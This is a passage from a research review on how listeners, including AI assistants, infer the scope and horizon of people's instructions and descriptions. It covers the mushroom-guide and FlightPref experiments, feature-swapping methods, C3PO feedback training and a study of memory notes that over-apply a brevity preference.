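The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because, also by definition, the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A literal robot that watches a pedagogic person therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot that watches a literal person.

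This result is weaker than it may seem, because a designer can choose the robot but not the person. Payoffs of 0.99, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 would satisfy the ranking. If people teach half the time, the pedagogic robot would then average 0.785 and the literal one 0.595. The theorem shows that the literal robot's results vary less with the kind of person it meets, but not which robot does better on average. That depends on how much each gains or loses in practice.

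Milli and Dragan looked for an answer in data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, across tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only from their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and then act in a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points.

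As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach. The pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage with those people, and it did when Milli and Dragan replaced them with simulated ones.

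Part of the explanation is that people differ. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

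Milli and Dragan tried to improve the robot's inferences by giving it a better model of people, one that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. The model predicted people's moves far better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They use a small example to show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but less useful for inferring its cause. The example has two possible objectives and three behaviours. The first and third behaviours each occur under only one of the objectives, and the second occurs under both. One model gets the overall frequencies about right but treats the second behaviour as equally likely under either objective. The other misjudges how common the third behaviour is but correctly identifies which objective makes the second more likely. On nine observations, the first model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the second model does,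 but it gives the true objectives a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second model.

For the mushroom picker, this means a more accurate account of how guides talk won't necessarily lead to better guesses about what they value. Milli and Dragan studied movement rather than language, and their robots had to judge whether a person was teaching, not how many choices the lesson was meant to cover. So their results can't settle which horizon a listener should assume, but they do give a reason to test listeners on what real people say.

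### The mushroom-guide experiment

Sumers and colleagues ran such a test on Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They recruited 119 people and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each of them played a guide and advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances.

The guide could see one patch and the tourist's itinerary. Some tourists would visit only that patch, and others would then visit one or three unknown patches alone, so the horizon was 1, 2 or 4. For each tourist, the guide picked "the most helpful utterance" from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The simulations had used 30 descriptions, but Sumers and colleagues dropped red, solid and the value zero so that choosing a description would take about as little effort as choosing an instruction. They also shuffled the values across features for each participant, in case colour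 caught people's attention more than texture, and gave no feedback on how the tourists fared.

The guides preferred instructions when the horizon (H) was one patch and descriptions when it was two or four. The change was large between one patch and two (χ² = 336.1, p < .001) but small and only just significant between two and four (χ² = 40.3, p = .04). Guides varied considerably in how often they gave instructions, but nearly all gave more descriptions as the horizon grew. The main text reports that 96 guides used both forms, while the appendix lists 93, plus three who gave only instructions and three who gave only descriptions. The appendix figures add up to 99, so 93 is probably right.

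People shifted towards descriptions, as the speaker model had predicted, but their training made the choice fairly easy. It explained that a tourist picks at random when the named mushroom is missing, and that descriptions give "general information" about kinds of mushrooms. The button for descriptions was labelled "Teach Them". Participants also knew exactly how many patches lay ahead. So the experiment shows that people can use a horizon sensibly when someone has explained what it is for. It gives less evidence that they do so unprompted, for example when they are talking to a travel agent about one flight and haven't thought about the next.

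### How well the listeners did

Sumers and colleagues then gave all 2,772 utterances to the modelled listeners. The first measure below is a listener's average reward over the 84 patches after a single utterance, out of a possible 1.75. The second is the regret of an agent that starts from the advice and then learns from its own experience over 25 choices.

| Listener | Average reward per patch | Regret after 25 choices |
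|---|---|---|
| No advice | n/a | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Every pragmatic listener did better than the literal one. The latent-horizon listener earned the most, 0.15 points more than the literal listener and 0.011 more than the one that was given the horizon.

A listener could do better by knowing less, which Sumers and colleagues attribute to the difference between real guides and modelled ones. The known-horizon listener knows the tourist's itinerary, but the guide may not have been thinking about it. If a guide tells a one-patch tourist that green is +2, the known-horizon listener has to explain this as a mistake by someone with H = 1. The latent-horizon listener can reach the better explanation that the guide was speaking more generally than the task required.

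The difference of 0.011 is too small to support a strong conclusion. The significance test treats the 2,772 utterances as independent, although each guide supplied 28 of them. Sumers and colleagues also chose β_S = 3 because it gave these two listeners their best results on the same utterances. Both listeners beat the literal one at every value from 1 to 10, but their order depends on the value. The known-horizon listener was ahead at β_S = 1 (0.87 against 0.85), the two were level at 2, and the latent-horizon listener was ahead from 3 upwards (0.91 against 0.89 at 10). A listener that assumes people are nearly perfect speakers therefore loses part of the benefit, as in the two-hypothesis example.

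The results for the fixed assumptions are more surprising. The listener that assumed H = 4 earned 0.91, 0.12 more than the literal listener and only 0.03 less than the best. This horizon was too long for about two thirds of the tourists, and the simulation had suggested that assuming too long a horizon would be worse than taking people literally. The listener that assumed H = 1, which had seemed safe, did much worse.

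Several things could explain this. Only a third of the tourists had a horizon of 1, while every speaker in the simulation did. The listeners in the experiment also assumed a less reliable speaker, so they drew weaker conclusions from what the speaker left out. The measure favors generalization, because it scores every utterance over all 84 patches, including utterances that a guide meant for only one. The reported averages also pool the three horizons, so gains with the other tourists could hide a real loss with those who had a horizon of 1. Assuming a long horizon could do more harm in an assistant whose users mostly make one-off requests.

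Nor does the experiment refute Milli and Dragan. Their warning concerns people who aren't teaching, and these participants had agreed to be guides.

### Why inference helped with instructions and hurt with descriptions

The average gain of 0.15 combines a gain on instructions with a small loss on descriptions. The latent-horizon listener earned 0.42 points per patch more than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions and 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. Both differences were statistically significant.

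Following an instruction literally leaves a lot of room for improvement. A literal listener told to "take the solid green one" averages only 0.50 points, because that mushroom is missing from most patches. A listener who inferred only that green is worth about +1 would average 1.12.

A description already applies to every patch where the feature appears, so pragmatic inference can add less to it and is more likely to distort it. The listener's model of the speaker gives no weight to truthfulness, so it predicts exaggeration, as in the first signaling-bandit simulations by Sumers and colleagues. When the listener hears "green is +2", it therefore allows that green may be worth less, and since +2 is the top of the scale, any doubt lowers its estimate. If the estimate fell from 2 to 1, the listener would pick green less reliably and its average reward would drop from 1.28 to 1.12.

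But the guides in the experiment almost always gave true descriptions, even when a false one would have earned the tourist more, so the doubt was misplaced. The two-hypothesis example has the same flaw. After hearing "green is +2", the latent-horizon listener gives a probability of 0.28 to the hypothesis that only spots matter, even though the sentence would be false under that hypothesis. A listener who knew that the guide never says anything false would rule it out.

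The attention checks may have encouraged participants to be truthful, so the results may overstate how truthful people are. Participants had to describe a set feature in each check, and Sumers and colleagues excluded anyone who gave its true value fewer than seven times out of eight. The true value was also the helpful one in those trials, so a speaker who cared only about reward would have passed too. But participants still learned from the checks that the true value was the right answer. The later tour-guide experiments, which fitted separate weights for truth and usefulness, also found that people care about both.

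Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the speaker model, which they expect to support stronger inferences. In the example, if the picker knows that the guide is truthful and hears "spotted is +1", the probability that only spots matter rises from 0.67 to 0.72. This is because a guide who cared only about spots would have just two true messages to choose from, so he would be more likely to pick this one. But colour matters most in the mushroom world, so the stronger inference takes the picker further from the truth.

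A cruder remedy is to take descriptions literally and use pragmatic inference only for instructions. Based on the reported gains, a listener that did this would have earned about 0.98 points per patch on these utterances, more than any listener Sumers and colleagues tested. This rule was chosen with the results already known, so the figure would need to be confirmed on new data.

### Advice followed by experience

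The regret figures come from the agent that keeps learning for itself by Thompson sampling, but now starts with the listener's conclusions as its beliefs. Sumers and colleagues ran it five times for each utterance and listener. When the listener took the advice and inferred the speaker's horizon, the agent's regret was about a fifth lower than without advice.

Here the known-horizon listener was best, at 9.42. It beat the latent-horizon listener by 0.13 points over 25 choices, a small but significant difference (p = .03). The listener that assumed H = 4 did worse than the latent-horizon listener by about the same amount. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the latent-horizon listener did worse than the known-horizon listener because it starts out unsure of both the weights and the horizon. Thompson sampling acts on random draws from the agent's beliefs, so a less certain agent experiments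 more and makes more early mistakes.

The literal listener did well at first and then fell behind. When the guide had given an instruction, this agent took the named mushroom whenever it could, whatever it had since learned. If told to take the solid green mushroom, it kept doing so even after discovering that the spotted green one was better. This was common because 57% of the instructions named something other than the best of the nine kinds. The best kind, the spotted green mushroom, grows in only a third of the patches, so a guide who always named the best mushroom present would name a different one two thirds of the time. The guides' instructions were good for the patch in view, but the agent kept following them after the patch had changed. Sumers and colleagues propose that an agent should follow an instruction early on and gradually shift to its own beliefs.

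How much the advice helps depends on how hard it is to learn alone. In the simulation, the agent saw the reward of every mushroom it took, with only a little noise added. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the settings were arbitrary and that noisier rewards would make the advice more useful. Learning alone isn't an option when a first mistake is fatal, as with poisonous mushrooms.

### Work since 2022

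Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants, or to have tested a latent-horizon listener on people who didn't know they would be guiding a set number of choices. The closest later studies change some other part of the problem.

In their follow-up, Sumers and colleagues combined truth and usefulness in one speaker, which addresses the failure with descriptions but not how a listener infers the speaker's horizon. In one of the language-model experiments by Liu and colleagues, the model received a ready-made description and could only send it or stay silent. Because the model could not give instructions, a listener would lose the clearest sign of a short horizon.

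*Language and Experience* (2025) extends the idea of learning from advice and experience together. Its agents treat what people tell them and what happens to them as two sources of evidence about the same unknown world, and they use both from the first interaction. The mushroom picker only had to find six weights, but these agents have to work out what kinds of objects there are, how the objects interact and what counts as winning.

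*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) tests language models as teachers, using materials and instructions matched to earlier experiments on human teachers. Each simulated teacher completed 40 trials, with access to the earlier ones but no feedback on what the learner did. The same method would suit the mushroom guides, with an itinerary for each tourist.

In all this work, the speakers were people or programs and the pragmatic listeners were programs. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which a machine speaks and a person has to fill in what it leaves out. Its speaker plans a series of alerts over a fixed horizon so that the listener will have accurate beliefs about whatever is critical at the time. Earlier speakers of this kind had addressed only simulated listeners, which always fill in the missing information as intended. A person might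 instead wonder whether the speaker had overlooked something.

The same doubt applies to the mushroom guide, because all three pragmatic listeners assume that he knows the value of every feature and considered every message he could have sent. If he says nothing about colour because he forgot it or never learned which colours are good, his silence is not evidence about colour, whatever his horizon. A listener that allowed for this would need another unknown besides the weights and the horizon, and would draw weaker conclusions from everything the guide left out.

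## What can be learned from people's own words over repeated choices?

The mushroom guides picked their advice from menus, so every utterance was either an instruction or a description, and each tourist got only one. People who talk to a travel agent choose their own words, often mix the two forms, and speak again when the agent makes a mistake. Lin and colleagues collected such conversations and built a listener that learns from them. The listener assumes that speakers want both to get the right flight now and to describe what they like. It gives each aim a fixed weight, without inferring how many choices the speaker had in mind.

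### Two aims and one weight

Let A be the set of flights on the screen, w the user's weights and u what she says. The speaker model is

P(u | w, A) = α · P_action(u | w, A) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w)

P_reward is the probability that she would say u to describe her weights, whatever flights are on the screen. P_action is the probability that she would say u to get the flight she wants:

P_action(u | w, A) = Σ_a P_refer(u | a, A) · P_opt(a | w, A)

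P_opt is the probability that she wants flight a. Lin and colleagues set it to 1 for the best flight in the set. P_refer is higher for words that would lead an instruction-following program to pick a.

Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's *nearsightedness*. At α = 1 the speaker only points at flights, and at α = 0 she only describes her preferences. They used α = 0.5 throughout.

A horizon of 2 also gives the present choice a weight of one half, but the two models predict different speech. The horizon speaker scores each message on both aims and looks for the best total. In the patch with a spotted red, a solid red and a striped blue mushroom, the best message at H = 2 was "spotted is +2", a compromise that is not the best message for either the present patch or later ones. A speaker who follows the mixture formula in effect picks one aim at random before talking and ignores the other.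 If she is perfectly reliable, and describes her preferences by naming the most valuable feature, she says "take the spotted red one" half the time and "green is +2" the other half.

α also does not indicate how many choices lie ahead, so a value of 0.5 fits a user with one more trip as well as one with fifty. The description term does not depend on which flights are likely to come up, so in the model a user who will only see nonstop flights is as likely to mention stops as anyone else.

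### The flight-booking game

In the game FlightPref, pairs of Mechanical Turk workers played a customer and an assistant. The customer received random weights, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, on eight features: the arrival time, four airlines, the longest stop, the number of stops and the price. Some customers therefore had to prefer expensive flights or long layovers.

Each game had six rounds with three flights in each. In the first round, the customer described the best flight. In later rounds, the assistant could guess or ask for another description. The pair gained 25 points for a correct guess, lost 100 for a wrong one and lost 20 for asking, so guessing made sense only if the assistant was at least 64% sure. The customer had good reason to say things that would still help in later rounds.

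Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games, about three per game. They tested their listeners on the 91 games with the highest scores. After each utterance, the listener updated its estimate of the weights and used it to choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three.

| Listener | Accuracy on new sets |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% |
| Actions alone (α = 1) | 52.8% |
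| Descriptions alone (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| The better of the two single-aim listeners, picked each round with hindsight | 62.9% |
| Exact weights for three random features, nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

The combined listener did nearly as well as one that knew three of the eight weights exactly. On flights like these, it would still do better on average by taking the penalty for requesting another description than by guessing.

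Adding descriptions to actions gained 6.3 points, but adding actions to descriptions gained only 1.3. Lin and colleagues found that the smaller gain was statistically significant over all rounds together, but when they split the results by number of utterances, it was significant only after five or more. Modelling the speaker mattered more. Two versions that predicted weights directly from the words, without working out how likely a speaker with those weights was to choose those words, reached only 53.6% and 52.7%. The choice of test games favours every listener, because the people in those games had communicated unusually well.

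### "The cheap JetBlue flight"

The hindsight listener, which Lin and colleagues call an oracle, outperformed the combined listener by 3.8 points, almost three times the combined listener's gain over descriptions alone. Utterances evidently differ enough that a single fixed weight loses information, and an agent that could judge each utterance separately might recover some of it.

But 62.9% is an upper bound, because the oracle picks a listener after the results are known. Luck can also raise the figure, when one listener's estimate happens to be closer to the truth for reasons unrelated to what the speaker meant.

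Descriptions contributed most to the gain when customers wrote at length about which airlines they would and wouldn't fly with. Actions contributed most with "the cheaper the better" and "like american airlines best". Both are general preferences rather than remarks about one flight, but they are short, and the chosen flight reveals something about the features they leave out. So the oracle's choice depends on how much information an utterance contains as well as how far beyond the current flight it applies.

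Lin and colleagues give "i like the cheap jetblue flight" as a hard case. The customer may like JetBlue in general, or she may be naming the airline just to identify a flight she wants for other reasons.

Say the screen shows a $200 JetBlue nonstop, a $200 Delta flight with two stops and a $500 JetBlue nonstop. A customer who likes low fares and few stops wants the first flight whether or not she cares about airlines, and "the cheap JetBlue flight" identifies it. Suppose she would use those words with probability 0.10 if she were only pointing. If she were describing her preferences, she would use them with probability 0.08 if she likes JetBlue and 0.01 if she doesn't care. These numbers are invented. With α = 0.5, and both possibilities equally likely beforehand,

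P(likes JetBlue | u) = (0.05 + 0.04) / (0.05 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.005) = 0.62

A listener that used only descriptions would be 89% sure, and one that used only actions would stay at 50%. In the mixture, the same numbers imply a rough judgment about this utterance, with a probability of 0.31 that she was describing and 0.69 that she was pointing. The latent-horizon listener makes a similar inference, but over a range of horizons instead of two kinds of speech.

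The answer depends on α, and knowing the customer would help a listener choose it. If she had identified flights by their exact price in past requests, the listener might raise α to 0.8, and its belief that she likes JetBlue would fall to 0.54. If she had usually explained her tastes, it might lower α to 0.2, and that belief would rise to 0.75. Lin and colleagues suggest adapting to the utterance or the user in this way as future work.

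The inference also depends on the other flights available. If the JetBlue flight had been the only cheap one, "the cheap flight" would have been enough to identify it, so adding "JetBlue" would suggest a real preference for the airline. The model largely fails to capture this because it doesn't penalize extra words.

### What later rounds add

To combine several utterances, the listener multiplies what it learned from the latest one by what it already believed:

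P(w | u₁, …, u_i) ∝ P(w | u_i, A_i) · P(w | u₁, …, u_{i−1})

Descriptions helped most at the start, when a single choice is compatible with many reward functions. Choices became more useful as the rounds went on. Lin and colleagues explain that customers kept mentioning the same few features, usually those with the most extreme weights, while each new choice gave information about all the features.

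The user from the first flight example, who minds each stop as much as an extra $200, shows why. If she takes a $450 nonstop over a $300 flight with one stop, the agent can infer that her penalty for a stop is more than 1.5 points. If she later takes a $300 flight with one stop over a $550 nonstop, the penalty must be less than 2.5 points. She might have called the flights she chose "the nonstop" and "the cheap one". Both descriptions are accurate, but the agent couldn't learn from them how much extra she would pay to avoid a stop, even if it heard them again.

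In FlightPref, the listener had to work out from the words which flight the customer meant, and its instruction-following component got this right only 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the updates where it was wrong, the combined listener's lead over descriptions alone after six utterances grew from 2 to 6 percentage points. A booking site could get the same benefit by letting users click on the flight as well as describe it. *QuickLAP* (2025) similarly combines physical corrections with words for semi-autonomous machines. A correction often changes several features at once, and the words help to identify the one the person cared about.

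Multiplying the evidence from each utterance is valid only if the utterances are independent given the weights, and in conversation they aren't. A customer who said in round one that she hates stops may not repeat it in round four, and a listener that interprets the later remark on its own can infer from the omission that stops matter less to her. She also speaks again only when the assistant has asked for help or guessed wrong, so her later remarks may be corrections.

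The formula also assumes that she wants the same thing in every round. *CUPID* (2025) tests language models on preferences that vary with context, which the models must infer from earlier conversations. The models often drew on conversations from the wrong context. When given the relevant ones, every model improved by roughly 20 to 30 points. Evidence from many rounds can therefore mislead an agent that doesn't check which rounds resemble the present one.

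The flight task of Qiu and colleagues, the best-studied successor to FlightPref, leaves out the customer's words. The untrained models did not improve meaningfully when given 30 rounds instead of five. Tsvilodub and colleagues later checked how the trained Gemma models combine evidence. The models' agreement with the ideal learner changed little when the earlier rounds were reordered or one of the user's choices was random, but fell when three were random. A learner should behave this way with choices, but the result doesn't show how well current models would combine remarks like those in FlightPref. Lin and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, so a current model would probably identify the intended flight more often, though it would still have to work out what role "JetBlue" played in the sentence.

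### Counting silence against a feature

In FlightPref, an omission affects the listener only through the probabilities of whole utterances. In an earlier project, *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) used an explicit rule, which assumed that teachers mention the important features and that unmentioned features aren't useful for making decisions.

In the experiment, 208 people played a game in pairs. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined by how much, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. The game had ten rounds. In each round the learner had eight seconds to collect objects, and then the teacher could send any messages they liked before the next round. Teachers praised or criticized what the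 learner had done in 63% of the rounds, described features in 34%, and told the learner what it should have done in 6%.

The literal version of the artificial learner measures how positive a message is, finds the features it refers to, and adjusts its weights to explain the sentiment, so "I think yellow is bad" lowers its estimate for yellow objects. The pragmatic version also treats a neutral mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and after each message it makes a second, strongly negative update to every feature the teacher left out. Because all the weights start at an average of zero, this second update pushes an unmentioned feature's weight below zero, and the learner then treats that feature as harmful. This rule is harsher than the complete-reward reading, although it made some sense in a game where the robot could leave objects alone.

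Another 148 people then taught one of three artificial learners. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten levels.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the human games | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. But the test added both rules at once, so it can't show how much the omission rule contributed. The rule about neutral mentions may explain much of the gain. A literal learner that finds no sentiment in "pink circles" treats the message as evidence that pink circles are worth nothing, which is nearly the opposite of what the teacher meant. In a separate test using only descriptions, where this problem would arise most, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6.

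The game also provides no evidence about speakers who care only about the present choice. Teachers wrote their messages after the robot had stopped moving, so the messages could help only on later levels.

We can apply the rule to a short-horizon speaker with the all-red mushroom patch. The guide says "spotted is +1", and the picker moves on to a patch with a solid green mushroom, a striped green one and a spotted blue one. If the omission rule has lowered every unmentioned weight to −1, the spotted blue mushroom scores 0 and the green ones −2 each. The gap between them doubles from 1 point to 2 because every colour loses the same amount, while the texture penalty applies only to the green mushrooms. With the same choice rule as before, the picker takes the blue mushroom 99.5% of the time instead of 91%, and its expected reward falls from −0.77 to −0.99.

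### Swapping what nobody mentioned

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, make a narrower assumption. They ask a person which of two options is better, which features are better, and which features mattered to the decision. They infer that the unmentioned features were irrelevant, swap those features' values between the two options, and add the result to the training data as a new comparison with the same winner. For example, if someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy blue one because of the colour, the learner can assume she also prefers a heavy green one to a light blue one.

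One answer can produce many comparisons. If only one of six features matters and the two mushrooms differ in the other five, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible exchanges. If three features matter, there are seven, and if all six matter, there are none. In simulations with six-feature mushrooms, learning was faster with this method than with ordinary comparisons, and the advantage was greatest when few features mattered.

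Peng and colleagues distinguish between assuming that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant in general and assuming that it is irrelevant in this context, for these particular values. The general assumption would let the learner fill in any value for that feature. They chose the contextual assumption because it is more cautious, and left comparing the two for later work.

The two methods differ greatly for the user who chose among three nonstop flights. She prefers $300 to $400 and mentions only the price. The cautious method swaps the two flights' numbers of stops, which changes nothing because both have zero, so it creates no false data. The general method could give the $300 flight two stops and still label it as the one she prefers, even though it would score −7 for her and the $400 nonstop flight would score −4.

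The cautious method can produce a wrong label when an unmentioned feature differs between the options. Let M be the part of the score difference between winner and loser that comes from the mentioned features, and U the part that comes from the rest. The person's choice shows that M + U > 0. After the exchange the difference is M − U, so the label stays correct only if M > U. Suppose each $100 lowers a flight's score by 1 point and each stop lowers it by 2. The user takes a $300 nonstop over a $400 flight with one stop and says "the cheaper one". The exchange produces a $300 flight with one stop (−5) and a $400 nonstop (−4), and labels the $300 flight as better even though its score is lower.

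The same thing can happen with the nine mushrooms. In nine pairs, one mushroom has both the better colour and the better texture, so a guide could point to it by mentioning either. Exchanging the unmentioned feature between the two mushrooms gives a tie in two of these pairs. In the other seven, the resulting label is correct if he mentioned colour and wrong if he mentioned texture. The method therefore depends on the speaker naming what mattered most, which someone who cares only about the present choice has no need to do.

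Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by asking people directly which features mattered. Their experiments don't test how often people answer as the method assumes. The simulated users listed exactly the features with any weight, so every exchange was valid. The 36 participants in their user study, 12 for each type of question, were also given reward functions to work from. Their answers again favoured the full method, and those who wrote descriptions didn't take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms.

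The test on flights is harder. Peng and colleagues sampled 20 reward functions from FlightPref with the customers' utterances, and used GPT-4 to turn the utterances into a list of relevant features. The customers were describing a flight to an assistant, and nobody had asked them what was important. When eight weights are drawn evenly from five values, an average of 1.6 are zero, so a customer who mentions two relevant features leaves out, on average, more than four others that matter to her. The method still learned faster than comparisons alone. This fits Lin and colleagues' observation that customers named the features with extreme weights, which makes M likely to exceed U. But those customers expected more rounds, so the result may not carry over to people making a single booking. Peng and colleagues also ignored the order of the rounds, which might have shown whether customers mentioned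 less as the game neared its end.

*Masked IRL* (2025) extends the idea to robots by using an instruction to infer which parts of a scene matter and filtering out the rest.

### Asking about the gaps

More recent work relies less on interpreting what people don't say and more on asking them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a program show people what it infers from each choice. After someone picks a film, for example, the program might suggest that she likes emotional depth and is indifferent to humour. She sees suggestions about three of ten features at a time. In one version she can confirm or remove each suggestion, and in another she can change its strength.

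About 900 people made 20 choices each, half between films and half between responses to moral dilemmas. The figures below compare a model that used the feedback with one that used only the choices. Both were tested on held-out choices.

| Feedback | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

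The feedback helped most when the model had seen few choices, and the two models converged as the number of choices grew. FlightPref showed a similar pattern, with words more useful early and choices more useful later.

People who confirmed or removed suggestions about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, although it predicted their choices no better. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood her. People were also asked what they would rather watch right now, so someone who confirms that she wants something funny may mean only that evening, and the program cannot distinguish this from a lasting taste.

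Current tests of travel agents are designed so that the agent has to ask the user questions. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a simulated user needs two to four bookings, such as flights, hotels and restaurants, and has preferences that the first request leaves out. Only one of the options for each booking satisfies all the user's preferences.

The best question to ask depends on which choices the answer is meant to inform. *Value of Information* (2026) includes a flight task in which a language model writes a question to help it decide among three available flights. If all three were nonstop, the model would never ask about stops. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead uses statistical patterns in a person's teaching to detect which features the teaching left underspecified, and asks about those. For the user who said "the cheapest", a question about stops would have helped only a month later, so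 whether to bother her with it depends on how many more flights the agent will book.

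## How do language models decide how widely an instruction applies?

Liu and colleagues studied language models as speakers, but an assistant is more often the listener. If a user says, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", the remark should change only some of the assistant's later answers. A latent-horizon listener would infer how far the remark reaches by considering what else the user could have said. In systems built on language models, a model usually just judges from the wording what the remark covers, and the system builds that judgment into its training, a saved note or a list of features to attend to.

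### Training a model on one sentence

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tried to change a model's behaviour permanently with remarks like the one about emojis. Their method, C3PO, first has GPT-4 list categories of prompt where the feedback might matter, then write prompts for each category. One piece of feedback asked the model to answer specific Python questions with a code snippet and no explanation.

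| Kind of prompt | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Yes |
| Near scope | "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" | No |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | No |

GPT-4 writes the first two kinds. The near-scope prompts resemble the feedback in wording or subject, but the feedback shouldn't apply to them, so they mark the boundary. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection and are the same for all feedback.

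The model then answers every prompt as it normally would. For in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback. Training minimizes

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the revised answer relative to the usual one. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own usual answers, which keeps its behaviour from changing where the feedback doesn't apply.

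Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B with 100 pieces of feedback, half from GPT-4 and half they wrote themselves. In the table below, the first score measures how much better the answers follow the feedback than the original model's did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second is the average size of the change on prompts where nothing should have changed.

| Method | In-scope improvement | Unwanted change elsewhere |
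|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| DPO term alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO removed 70% of the unwanted change and lost 17% of the improvement. Having the model reason first removed about half of the unwanted change but also 41% of the improvement, so it mostly made the model apply the feedback less often everywhere. Stephan and colleagues could also add together the adjustments for two pieces of feedback, with almost no loss in the ten pairs they tried.

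These scores measure how well the model learned the boundary GPT-4 drew. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts, the test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, and GPT-4 also graded most of the answers. Nobody checked whether a user who gave the feedback would have drawn the same boundary. This matters little when the feedback states its scope, as "emails to my boss" does, but if a user says only "shorter, please", GPT-4 has to invent the categories. The method also doesn't represent how many later answers the user had in mind, so the feedback applies indefinitely within the categories GPT-4 chose.

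Much later work trains models on comments about single answers. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn from a prompt, a critique of the first answer and a corrected answer. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains directly on the words of the feedback instead of converting them to a score. *More Than a Score* (2026) still lists trying to limit changes in unrelated contexts as one of several approaches. For assistants that talk to the same person for months, the question of scope now comes up mainly in research on memory.

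### Notes that outlast the request

Many assistants save short notes about a user and place them in front of the model in later conversations. When the model writes down a remark made for one occasion, the remark can end up applying to later ones too. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), a scripted user asked five models to summarize a news article in two lines, and the models then wrote notes for later. GLM-5.3 Flash recorded a preference for brevity in 45% of these conversations. The note applied to everything the user would ask afterwards, although she had wanted only one short summary.

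The mistake did little measurable harm. Cahyono used 100 everyday questions for which a good answer has to include two or three critical points. For example, someone with an attached garage who asks where to put a generator out of the rain needs a warning about carbon monoxide. GLM's answers missed a critical point 11% of the time after the news summary and 9% of the time with neutral memory. If each self-written note had done as much damage as an explicit preference for short answers, the rate would have risen by about 8 percentage points.

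Adding the explicit preference "prefers short, simple answers" to memory had a much larger effect, shown in this table. The last column covers 20 questions that depend on the user's own values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. Models with neutral memory almost never chose for the user on these questions.

| Model | Misses a critical point, neutral memory | Misses a critical point, with the preference | Chooses for the user, with the preference |
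|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Between 78% and 96% of the answers that missed a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers can include warnings. With the preference in memory, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and still told the user to keep the generator at a distance.

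The models were right that this user meant her remark to cover many choices, but wrong about which contexts she had considered. Someone who asks for short answers is probably thinking of ordinary questions, much as the designer in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example thought of grass and dirt but not lava. A preference can therefore have a long horizon without applying everywhere.

Cahyono also tested two remedies, using a more demanding memory and a user who asked for a simple answer. The first was a one-line instruction never to omit anything that could change the user's decision and to mention any gaps. It mostly produced disclaimers. Gemini's silent omissions fell from 54% of answers to 5%, but it still missed a critical point in 58%, down from 68%. The second remedy had the model list the essential points without seeing the user's profile, then apply her preferences. This restored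 more of the missing content in four of the five models. It also reduced how often DeepSeek chose for the user, from 60% to 15%. With this method, the preference can still affect how the answer is written, but it has less influence over what information the user gets.

### Does writing a note widen the reach of a remark?

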